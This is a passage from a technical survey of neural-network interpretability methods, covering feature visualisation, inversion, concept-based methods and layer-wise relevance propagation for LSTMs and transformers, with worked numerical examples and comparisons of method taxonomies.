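Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks via Deep Generator Networks*, used a second network as the prior. This generator G turns a code y, a list of numbers, into an image that resembles a photograph. They searched for the code that maximises

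h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

and obtained images that looked almost real. But a generator trained on photographs tends to produce photograph-like images whatever the unit has learned.

To see how much came from the generator, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered classes, they had shuffled the quarters of each photograph, swapped the colour channels, or blurred the images. With the same generator, the images produced for the altered classes' units showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out details. This is good evidence that the images reflect the network as well as the prior. However, they had chosen the search settings that gave the best-looking images. The images were also worse for networks whose architecture differed from the one used to train the generator, so a poor image may be due to the generator.

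How strong the prior should be depends on the purpose. Montavon and colleagues advise using a weak prior to check a model, because a prior that fits the data too closely can hide the model's failures. A stronger prior is better for studying a concept the model already predicts correctly, since a weak one lets the search move far from real examples.

A single image can mislead, even if it is realistic. In *Feature Visualization*, the first image for one unit suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the unit was found to react mainly to fur texture. It also reacted to a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit reacted to cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that single units aren't always the right things to interpret. Similarly, motorbikes come in too many colours and views for one picture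 to represent the class, according to the slides of the *ICASSP 2017 Tutorial on Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, by Montavon, Samek and Müller.

When a synthesised image suggests something about a network, it helps to check it on real inputs. When Nguyen and colleagues synthesised videos for a network that recognises human activities, the frames didn't follow smoothly from one another. They then shuffled the frames of a real video and found that the network's decision hardly changed. A heatmap over one frame could not have revealed that the network ignored the order.

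### Reading an image back from a layer

Inversion starts from a real image's activations in some layer and tries to recover the image. It shows what information the layer has kept. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, search for the image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ0‖² / ‖Φ0‖² + R(x)

where Φ(x) is the layer's response to x, Φ0 is the response to the original image, and R penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

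In the example network, the hidden activations for (3, 1) are (4, 1), and no other input produces them. The activations for (1, 1) are (2, 0), but (0, 2) gives the same values, as does every other input with x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 ≤ 2x2. The activations don't distinguish these inputs, so which one the search returns depends on the penalty. With a penalty that favors small values, it would return (1, 1).

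On a network trained on ImageNet, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that all the convolutional layers retained photographically faithful information about the image, though it became fuzzier in later layers. From the upper layers they recovered rearranged parts, such as several copies of a flamingo at different positions and sizes. The activations of the recovered and original images rarely differed by more than 20%, and the difference averaged 8.5% at the last layer. But with a much weaker penalty, images that barely looked natural matched the activations just as well, so a close match doesn't mean that the recovered image is the right one.

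Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict the image from a layer's activations. Minimising the squared error makes that network return the average of all the natural images that could have produced those activations. If the only candidates were two equally common images, (1, 1) and (0, 2), it would return (0.5, 1.5), which might never occur itself. In real images the averaging appears as blur, and the amount of blur indicates how much the layer has discarded. They acknowledge in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) that this averaging makes the reconstructions too smooth.

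Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions kept colours and rough positions even when they started from the class scores, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the upper layers lost colour and position. The network that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained to reconstruct images has its own prior, which could explain part of the difference. When they inverted hand-designed features computed from greyscale images, their network often coloured grass and sky correctly, although the features contained no colour.

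A test with an apple is more convincing. When a red apple was recoloured green or blue, the new colour could still be recovered from the class scores, though prior knowledge about apples would hardly suggest blue. Setting the five largest scores to zero made little difference to the reconstruction, so most of this information was in the small scores of the unlikely classes. Inversion thus reveals information in a layer that a heatmap for the winning class would not show, but the decision may not depend on that information.

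### Matching units to named concepts

With both of these methods, a person has to look at a picture and decide what it shows. Bau, Zhou and others replaced that judgement with a measurement in 2017. Their method, Network Dissection, uses a collection of about 63,000 images in which people have marked the regions that show each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, it finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. It then marks the regions above that level and compares them with the labelled regions for each concept:

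IoU = area in both / area in either

This ratio, intersection over union, is computed over the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the ratio is above 0.04. This threshold is low. If a unit marks 100 pixels, people have marked 420 pixels as "cat", and 20 pixels are in both, the ratio is 20 / 500 = 0.04, even though 80 of the unit's 100 pixels lie outside the cat.

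Bau, Zhou and others also tested whether single units are worth studying. They rotated the axes of a layer, which made each new "unit" a mixture of the old ones without losing information. According to *Feature Visualization*, they found the original units interpretable more often than random directions. They concede that the method misses any concept that people haven't labelled. It also measures only where a unit is active, so a unit could detect cats very well and have no effect on the class score.

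In 2015, Karpathy and others studied individual units, called cells, in recurrent networks that read text one character at a time. These cells carry memory forward as the network reads. The researchers coloured the text according to one cell's value and found cells that tracked the length of a line or were active only inside quotation marks. They could not identify a role for many other cells.

### A concept as a direction

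In 2018 Kim and others introduced a method that lets the user define the concept. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts with example images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, stands for "stripes". The sensitivity of the class score to the concept for an image x is the directional derivative

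S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the vector of activations that x produces in that layer, and h computes the class score from it. This is how fast the score changes if one moves the activations a little towards "stripes". The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images, such as all the zebras, for which S(x) is positive.

The example network shows why the score needs a significance test. Its output is h1 + 2h2, so the gradient at the hidden layer is always (1, 2). Any direction v therefore gives S the same sign for every input, and the TCAV score is either 0 or 1. A meaningless direction would score 1 about half the time, so such directions average about 0.5. Kim and others repeat the procedure with many random sets and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They discard concepts that fail the test.

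TCAV can test whether a concept matters to a whole class, such as stripes to zebras, and the concept need not occupy a particular region. It could in principle handle the sepia tone that LIME could not explain. But the TCAV score counts only signs, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image still scores 1. The result also depends on the example images. If most of the striped examples show clothing, the vector may partly represent cloth. Because S is a slope, it also shares the gradient's weakness where the class score is flat.

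### Sending relevance through internal units

Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pointed out that pictures of single units don't show how the units "actually connect to what the network does in practice". Decomposition offers a way to show that connection. Montavon and colleagues had noted in 2017 that one can filter a backward pass to include only the relevance that flows through a particular unit or feature map.

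Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and others introduced in 2022, develops this idea into a method. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation but, in a given layer, passes on only the relevance of a chosen unit or group of units. This gives one heatmap per unit. For the example network at input (3, 1), the heatmaps are the two hidden units' messages under the basic rule, (3, 1) and (6, −4). The ordinary heatmap shows only their sum, (9, −3), which hides the positive part of x2's score. To find out what a unit stands for, CRP collects the images in which the unit received the most relevance, which need not be the ones that activated it most.

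*Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* (Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, 2025) gives the example of a network that classifies Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. CRP showed which concepts the network associated with "diseased" and "healthy", so researchers could compare them with brain regions known to medicine. However, the maps depend on the propagation rule. Under the z-plus rule, the second unit's heatmap would be (2, 0). A person also has to name each concept, which is difficult if one unit reacts to cats, foxes and cars.

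Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), by Chormai and others, divides a layer's activations into groups of directions, called subspaces, and gives each its own share of the relevance. This drops the assumption that concepts correspond to single units. At the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are (4, 1) and the slopes of the output are (1, 2), so the units have relevances of 4 and 2. Along the diagonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1, the relevances are 7.5 and −1.5, which also sum to 6.

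Every such rotation conserves the total relevance, so conservation cannot determine which directions are meaningful. DRSA learns meaningful directions from data by searching for subspaces that each carry a lot of relevance, but for different inputs. This can separate concepts that share units, but the user has to choose the layer and the number of subspaces, and then name the subspaces.

### Graphs of contributions in a language model

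Researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied a similar idea to a language model in 2025. They first trained a replacement for some of the model's layers. It consists of a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and these features are easier to name than the original units. For a given prompt, the researchers then held fixed the model's attention, which is how much each word draws on the words before it. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so each contribution is an activation times a weight, as in a linear model. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the output.

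In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph included a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer, "Austin". An input heatmap could have marked "Dallas" and "capital" as important, but it could not have shown the intermediate step through Texas. The researchers tested such paths by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether its answer changed as predicted.

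They also concede that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original layers exactly, so each graph contains unexplained error terms. The replacement may also reach the same output in a different way from the original. And because the attention is fixed, the graphs don't explain why the model drew on one word rather than another.

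### Was there a second wave?

In its 2025 retrospective, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute sorts this history into three waves. In the first, from 2012 to 2018, researchers explained individual predictions. In the second, from 2018 to 2023, they tried to understand the model's internal mechanisms and concepts, with CRP and DRSA as notable contributions. In the third, since 2023, they have aimed to account systematically for every component. The institute's example of this third wave is SemanticLens, a system from the same Berlin groups. Samek compares the aim to the way engineers document the millions of parts in an airliner.

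The dates fit the work in Berlin better than the field as a whole. Activation maximisation and inversion both came before LRP, and Network Dissection appeared in 2017. The change around 2018 was that researchers increasingly combined the study of units with attribution, as in Google's work and later in CRP.

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends decomposition to training. It expresses a trained model's output as the untrained model's output, which serves as the baseline, plus a contribution from every combination of parameter, training example and training step, and a term for weight decay, the routine shrinking of weights. The calculation resembles integrated gradients but averages slopes along the path of the weights instead of the inputs. In a test on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, it reproduced 74.8% of the model's decisions with 10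 points per training step and all of them with 100.

As with Optimal Brain Damage, the scores can guide pruning. On a small image network, Eichin and colleagues deleted between 70% and 99% of the weights without retraining and kept accuracy comparable to an established method's. The full set of scores is too large to store for most models, so users usually have to sum them over layers, examples or steps. *ExPLAIND* can trace a prediction to training examples, but not to pixels or words in the input, because it doesn't score input features.

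## How is decomposition carried through gates and attention?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a neuron's relevance among the terms of a weighted sum, but networks that process text also multiply signals together, and a product has no such terms. Recurrent networks multiply a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. Transformers multiply the information from each word by an attention weight. The network computes its gates and attention weights from the input, whereas the weights of a linear layer are fixed.

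Gradient times input overcounts even a single product. Suppose that a gate g = 0.5 multiplies the signal s = 6, the output of the example network at (3, 1), to give z = g × s = 3. The slope of z is s with respect to the gate and g with respect to the signal, so slope times value is 6 × 0.5 = 3 for the gate and 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the signal. These scores add up to 6, twice z, because each factor gets credit for the whole product. With ten gates in a row, the product has eleven factors, and their scores add up to eleven times the final output.

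### A gate that gets nothing

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate:

Rg = 0, Rs = Rz

In the example, the signal gets 3, and the basic LRP rule splits this into 4.5 for x1 and −1.5 for x2, so the total is now correct.

They designed the rule for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one word at a time and keep a memory. At each word, the network computes

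new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new signal

The gates still influence the explanation because they scale the two terms. If the old memory is 2, the new signal is 5 and the gates are 0.9 and 0.1, the terms are 1.8 and 0.5. The old memory then gets 78% of the relevance, even though the new signal is larger. Arras and her co-authors justify the rule by arguing that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. But the resulting explanation doesn't show what set the gate. If one word opens a gate and another supplies the signal, the second word gets all the relevance that passes through the gate, although the signal might have been blocked without the first.

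They tested the rule on an LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The LSTM processed each sentence in both directions and classified 46.3% of the test sentences correctly. For the class "very positive", the words with the highest LRP scores included "funnier", "charm" and "polished", but also "wall" and "screen". Squared slopes were highest for words with a strong meaning of any kind, such as "broken-down" and "mournfully". LRP scores also depended on context. For the class "very negative", "not" counted in favour of the class before "good" and against it before "horrible".

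Arras and colleagues then deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. In sentences that the network had classified correctly, accuracy fell fastest when they deleted the words with the highest LRP scores. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first. LRP again did best, and squared slopes did worse than random deletion. This second result was almost inevitable, because squared slopes have no sign and can't single out words that count against the class. Gradient times input, which has a sign, would have been a harder comparison.

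*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also gave the gates no relevance when it applied LRP to LSTMs.

### What attention multiplies

A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an image into patches. In each attention layer it computes three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of token j by the key of every token i, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights Aji that add up to 1. The output for token j is

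Oj = Σ Aji Vi

where Vi is the value of token i. Each layer has several of these units, called heads, working side by side. An input therefore affects the output both through the values and through the weights that multiply them.

Many researchers had read attention weights as an explanation. Rollout multiplies the weights through all the layers to trace them back to the input. But neither method depends on the class being explained, and both ignore the value vectors. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied LRP to a transformer, but only to score the heads, so it didn't propagate relevance all the way back to the input words.

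In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) proved that the usual propagation conserves relevance when a network adds two signals but generally not when it multiplies them. Addition can still produce large scores of opposite sign, which is a problem in transformers because they add each layer's input to its output. For example, if the two signals are 100 and −99, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99. Chefer, Gur and Wolf rescale the scores so that each signal's total lies between zero and the incoming relevance. The scores in this example become about 0.503 and 0.497, which makes them stable but gives a positive score to the signal that lowered the sum.

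In each layer, "Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization" multiplies the relevance of every attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. It then combines the layers as rollout does. After these steps, the final map is no longer a decomposition of the class score.

Chefer and colleagues tested their method on a vision transformer by masking the pixels of ImageNet photographs, most relevant first, and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.0%, rollout 20.1% and LRP with only positive shares 41.9%. The LRP maps were also roughly the same for different classes, as one would expect from the rank-one theorem of Sixt and colleagues. The advantage over rollout is modest on this test, but rollout can't produce a different map for each class. The comparison did not include gradient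 times input.

### Treating some terms as constants

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, started from gradient times input and found two kinds of layer where it fails to conserve relevance. One is the attention head, where total relevance changes by an amount that depends on how the tokens vary together with the scores that enter the softmax. The network computes those scores from the tokens, so the change is rarely zero.

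The other is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Here nearly all the relevance disappears:

Σ R(xi) = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) Σ R(yi)

where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance survives.

For example, the activations (3, 1) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so layer normalisation turns them into (1, −1). It also turns (6, 2) into (1, −1), because doubling the activations doubles their standard deviation. With only two activations, the first output is 1 whenever the first activation is larger. Its slopes are therefore zero, and gradient times input gives (0, 0) for an output of 1. The saturation problem thus recurs in every normalisation layer.

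Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. In the small case, the first output becomes (x1 − x2) / 2, which gives the scores 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. As in the gate rule for LSTMs, the attention weights get no relevance and the values get all of it. The method takes only a few changes to the code, after which one computes gradient times input as usual.

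They tested it on nine data sets of text, molecules and digits. They added tokens or patches to an empty input in order of relevance and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On one set of film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the normalisation rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. Most of the improvement on the other data sets also came from normalisation, and on two of them the attention rule alone made the scores slightly worse.

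On the digits, gradient-times-input violated conservation about as badly as a method can, with the sums of its scores almost anticorrelated with the network's outputs. Yet it scored 0.942 on the test, against 0.948 for the new rules. This kind of test depends mainly on the order of the scores, which can be good even when their total is meaningless.

Ali and colleagues also used the rules to look for bias in a public model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but some names strongly affected the prediction, with "lee" and "barry" pushing it towards positive and "chan" and "castro" towards negative.

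### Sending relevance through the attention weights

If the attention weights get no relevance, the explanation can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. *AttnLRP*, by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), therefore sends relevance through them too. At a product, each of the N factors gets an equal share, 1/N of the relevance. For z = g × s with g = 0.5 and s = 6, the gate and the signal get 1.5 each. The Shapley value with a zero baseline gives the same answer, because neither factor produces anything without the other. For the sum over tokens in attention, the rule is

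R(Aji) = Σ Aji Vip / (2 Ojp + ε) × R(Ojp)

where p runs over the entries of the value vector. The values get their half by the same formula, summed over j.

The attention weights then pass their relevance through the softmax to the scores xi that entered it:

R(xi) = xi (Ri − si Σ Rj)

where si is the softmax output and Ri its relevance. This step doesn't conserve relevance. Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, so the outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the first output has a relevance of 1. The first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets nothing. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining 0.76 to a hidden bias, on the grounds that a softmax still returns equal weights when all its inputs are zero.

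They derive all these rules from Taylor expansions, but around different kinds of points. For the softmax they expand around the actual input and keep a bias. For layer normalisation they expand around zero, because expanding around the actual input would lose nearly all the relevance, and this gives the rule of Ali and colleagues. Each choice is sensible, but Sixt and Landgraf had criticised this freedom to choose the expansion point in deep Taylor decomposition, so support for the rules has to come mostly from the tests.

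The table's first three result columns measure how much a model's response differs between removing the most relevant parts first and removing the least relevant parts first. The last column gives the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer. Higher values are better in every column.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
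|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP came first in every column, but the new attention rules explain only part of its lead. For the vision transformer, Achtibat and colleagues also used the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions and reduces noise. Adding that rule to the method with constant attention weights raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, so the treatment of attention accounts for only the last 0.13. The large gap on Mixtral also comes from the model's many products outside attention, since Mixtral sends each token through a few of several "expert" subnetworks and multiplies signals inside them.

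The backward pass also scores the units inside the model. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the small language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and one of the units scored as relevant responds to texts about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched that unit off and strongly amplified another that responds to sweets. The model then placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the units affect the output, but amplifying a unit far beyond its usual range is weak evidence of how the model normally uses it.

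### An outside test

The people who devised these rules also ran the above comparisons with gradient methods. An independent study, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), found that the product rule violates implementation invariance, because its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. Take f = x1 x2 x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network that first computes x1 x2 gives the scores (6, 6, 12), while one that first computes x2 x3 gives (12, 6, 6). Splitting the output equally among all three factors at once would give (8, 8, 8).

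In ordinary attention, the softmax between the two matrix products prevents regrouping them. Some transformers omit the softmax, and You et al. trained small networks of this kind on handwritten digits. The two ways of grouping the products gave scores that were not fully correlated.

They also compared AttnLRP with the version that treats attention weights as constants, using BERT, a language model, on two sets of film reviews. The constant version agreed better with the effect of removing one word at a time, mainly because of the middle and late layers. In the early layers, AttnLRP's rule could be more helpful. You et al. suspect that AttnLRP agreed less well because of the softmax step. If all its inputs are equal, the weights are equal by default, but AttnLRP still spreads relevance over them.

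These results weaken the claim that sending relevance through the attention weights makes an explanation more faithful. They don't settle which version is better, because removing one word at a time is an imperfect standard. It misses redundant evidence, and in the example with three factors it gives each factor a score of 24. Those scores add up to 72, so no method that conserves the output of 24 could match them.

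### Relevance patching

Researchers who study the inside of language models often use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, replace one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second, and measure how the output changes. This tests the component directly but takes a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (activation in second run − activation in first run) × slope

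Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), short for relevance patching, keeps the same formula but replaces the slope with an LRP coefficient, which is a component's relevance divided by its activation.

Layer normalisation shows why this can help. In the small case above, replacing (3, 1) with (1, 3) changes the first output from 1 to −1. The slopes are zero, so attribution patching predicts no change. With the standard deviation held constant, the coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × (−2) − 0.5 × 2 = −2, which equals the actual change.

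RelP also replaces the slope of a smooth activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, as the basic LRP rule does. For gates, it halves the slope of the product, which corrects the double counting at z = g × s. In a ReLU network without gates or normalisation, RelP would give the same estimates as attribution patching.

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts. The prompts were sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to A", where the model must predict the final name. The table shows the correlation between each method's estimates and the results of actual patching, with attribution patching first and RelP second. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and the feed-forward layers are the fully connected ones between the attention layers.

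| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 and 0.968 | 0.979 and 0.962 | 0.195 and 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 and 0.853 | 0.461 and 0.965 | 0.006 and 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 and 0.769 | 0.942 and 0.956 | 0.910 and 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 and 0.549 | 0.395 and 0.569 | 0.471 and 0.622 |

RelP was better in all but one of these cells. The jump from 0.006 to 0.956 is the most striking result, but it isn't typical. The correlations were lowest for Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, which is a concern for anyone who wants to apply the method to much larger ones. The task also uses only one, very regular kind of sentence. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching in 2022, is a co-author, so that method was probably tested fairly.

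In a second test, Jafari and colleagues looked for the internal features that a small model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. RelP found sets of features about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along its path.

They used the ordinary gradient for attention, and the gains for attention outputs were mostly small. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses RelP to find the components behind a behaviour, but also holds the attention weights constant, as the attribution graphs described earlier do.

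### Rules for every operation

Each new architecture has needed new rules, and a missing rule can go unnoticed. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, had no special rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the rules had also neglected information about each token's position.

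*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients, such as additions and multiplications, in an attempt to avoid designing new ones for each architecture. This should make LRP much easier to apply to a new model. But it also makes the explanation depend on how a programmer wrote the function, and the example with three factors shows that writing the same function differently can change the scores.

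*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies rules like AttnLRP's to transformers that forecast time series, and averages the absolute relevance scores over many examples as a substitute for the average squared slope. The two measures can rank the inputs differently, as the investment example showed.

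## How were the methods sorted into families, and does the sorting hold?

Samek, Montavon and Müller sorted 26 works on explanation into five groups on a slide titled "Historical remarks on Explaining Predictors", in their *Tutorial on Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models in Computer Vision*. They gave the tutorial on 18 June 2018 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, according to the project page of Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin. The slide is a useful summary of the methods described so far, but it groups them by several criteria at once, and some methods from different groups give exactly the same scores.

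### The slide of 2018

| Group | Works |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Sensitivity methods of Mørch, Baehrens and Simonyan; gradient times input; DeepLIFT; integrated gradients; Grad-CAM?; an overview of gradients and decomposition? |
| Decomposition | LRP; deep Taylor decomposition; LRP for LSTMs; prediction difference analysis; excitation backprop? |
| Optimisation | LIME; the masks of Fong and Vedaldi; PatternAttribution |
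| Deconvolution | The deconvnet; guided backpropagation |
| Understanding the model | Activation maximisation by Erhan, Yosinski and Nguyen; inversion by Mahendran and Vedaldi and by Dosovitskiy and Brox; Karpathy's study of recurrent cells; Network Dissection; TCAV |

This table is partly a reconstruction, because slide-sharing sites have kept the slide's words but not its layout. Question marks show the least certain placements. The overview in the first row, by Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), compares gradients with decomposition, so it could belong to either group.

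Another slide in the tutorial helps explain three of the groups. Samek and colleagues repeat that LRP measures contributions and sensitivity analysis measures the effect of changes. They add that deconvolution finds a pattern in the image that matches the classified object, but that nobody has specified how this pattern relates to f(x). They conclude that "each method solves a different problem", which is a good reason to give deconvolution its own group, although the group has only two members and shorter accounts leave it out.

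The methods in the optimisation group share a procedure but explain different things. LIME fits a linear model, Fong and Vedaldi search for a mask, and PatternAttribution learns from data which part of a neuron's input carries the signal. The slide therefore has two groups named after a tool (gradients and optimisation), one named after a property of the scores (decomposition) and one named after the thing explained (the model). A method can easily fit more than one group. Activation maximisation, for example, is an optimisation that follows a gradient to understand the model.

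The slide also includes no method based on the Shapley value, although Štrumbelj and Kononenko had published one in 2010 and SHAP had appeared in 2017. It lists Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet but not occlusion, which they introduced in the same paper.

### The same group's other schemes

In the slides for their March 2017 ICASSP tutorial, Montavon and colleagues drew a tree that first separates interpreting models from explaining decisions. The branch for interpreting models divides into activation maximisation, which focuses on the model, and data generation, which focuses on the data. The branch for explaining decisions divides into sensitivity analysis and decomposition. Decomposition starts with Poulin's additive classifiers of 2006 and Landecker's contribution propagation of 2013, followed by LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. The 2018 slide omits Poulin and Landecker, which leaves LRP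 as the earliest work in its group.

The tree sorts methods by the question they are used to answer. Simonyan's 2013 paper appears in both main branches because it contains artificial images of whole classes as well as gradient maps of single photographs. This is a strength of the tree, since it sorts uses of a method rather than papers. Samek and Müller (2017), in *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning*, used the same division and gave a medical example, in which a drug regulator may want to know the most common symptoms of a disease, while a patient wants to know about their own.

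In 2019, Samek and Müller, in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, kept the question and the method apart by making two lists. The first covers what one can explain: learned representations, individual predictions, the model's overall behaviour, or the model's relation to representative training examples. The second covers how one gets the explanation, and it has four classes:

- surrogates, such as LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one near the input
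- local perturbations, which include gradients as well as occlusion, prediction difference analysis and the masks of Fong and Vedaldi
- propagation, which uses the model's internal structure and includes LRP, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation
- meta-explanations, which go beyond single predictions

The first three classes are roughly ordered by how much access to the model a method needs, from only running it to inspecting its layers. The order isn't strict, because the local perturbation class includes both gradient methods, which need derivatives, and occlusion, which doesn't. Samek and Müller group SmoothGrad with the surrogates because it samples around the input, but concede that it could also be called a gradient method.

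Their main example of a meta-explanation is spectral relevance analysis, which clusters the heatmaps of many images to find the strategies a classifier uses. For a classifier of horse pictures, it found four clusters. In one, the classifier detected the horse and rider, and in another it relied on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two it relied on a copyright tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. This method would be hard to place in the 2017 tree, because it starts by explaining decisions and ends with a description of the model.

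In the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), Samek, Montavon and colleagues sorted methods by mechanism into four families: local surrogates, occlusion, gradient-based methods and LRP. The Shapley value now falls under occlusion, because it removes features in many combinations instead of one at a time. But its approximation Kernel SHAP fits a linear surrogate to the results of those removals, so it would belong equally well among the local surrogates.

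| Method | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Gradients | Local perturbations | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Local perturbations | Gradients |
| LIME | Optimisation | Surrogates | Surrogates |
| Masks of Fong and Vedaldi | Optimisation | Local perturbations | Occlusion |
| LRP | Decomposition | Propagation | LRP |

Several other methods moved to a different family between 2018 and 2019. DeepLIFT, PatternAttribution and Grad-CAM moved to propagation, and prediction difference analysis moved from decomposition to local perturbations. The researchers had sorted the same methods by a different criterion, so a family name is not very informative unless the reader knows the criterion behind it.

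### Equal scores in different groups

The example network provides a simple test of whether the groups of 2018 reflect what the scores mean. If they do, methods should give similar answers within a group and usually disagree across groups. The output is 6 at (3, 1) and 9 at (4, 1). Missing inputs and the baseline are zero throughout.

| Method | Group in 2018 | Scores at (3, 1) | Sum | Scores at (4, 1) |
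|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | Gradients | 9 and 9 | 18 | 9 and 9 |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | 9 and −3 | 6 | 12 and −3 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 9 and −3 | 6 | 12 and −3 |
| LRP, basic rule | Decomposition | 9 and −3 | 6 | 12 and −3 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) | Decomposition | 7 and −1 | 6 | 12 and −3 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | Decomposition | 5 and 1 | 6 | 8 and 1 |
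| LIME, equal weights | Optimisation | 7 and −1 | 6 | 10 and −1 |
| Shapley value | Not on the slide | 7 and −1 | 6 | 10 and −1 |
| Occlusion | Not on the slide | 5 and −3 | 2 | 8 and −3 |

At both inputs, the basic LRP rule gives the same scores as two methods from the gradients group. Proofs for ReLU networks showed that this agreement doesn't depend on the particular numbers used here. The squared gradient and gradient times input are in the same group, but only gradient times input counts x2 against the prediction. The basic and z-plus rules are both versions of LRP, but they differ in the sign they give x2.

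However, two methods can agree at a single input by coincidence, as the alpha-beta rule and the Shapley value do at (3, 1). LIME with equal weights does always match the Shapley value for two input variables. It generally doesn't for three or more, so Kernel SHAP has to use special weights to recover the Shapley values.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) suggests why such matches are common. It shows that if a model is smooth enough, any method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero for a linear model. The example network isn't smooth, because it has a kink where its second hidden unit switches, but we can still compare its scores with gradient times input. At (3, 1), the switch makes the Shapley value differ from gradient times input by −2 for x1 and +2 for x2.

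The same paper concludes that known faults of gradient times input, such as its tendency to act like an edge detector, may carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms, whatever its family name. The extent should depend on the size of the remainder, which can be large in a strongly nonlinear network.

### Three awkward placements

If the reconstruction of the 2018 slide is right, three of its placements are hard to defend.

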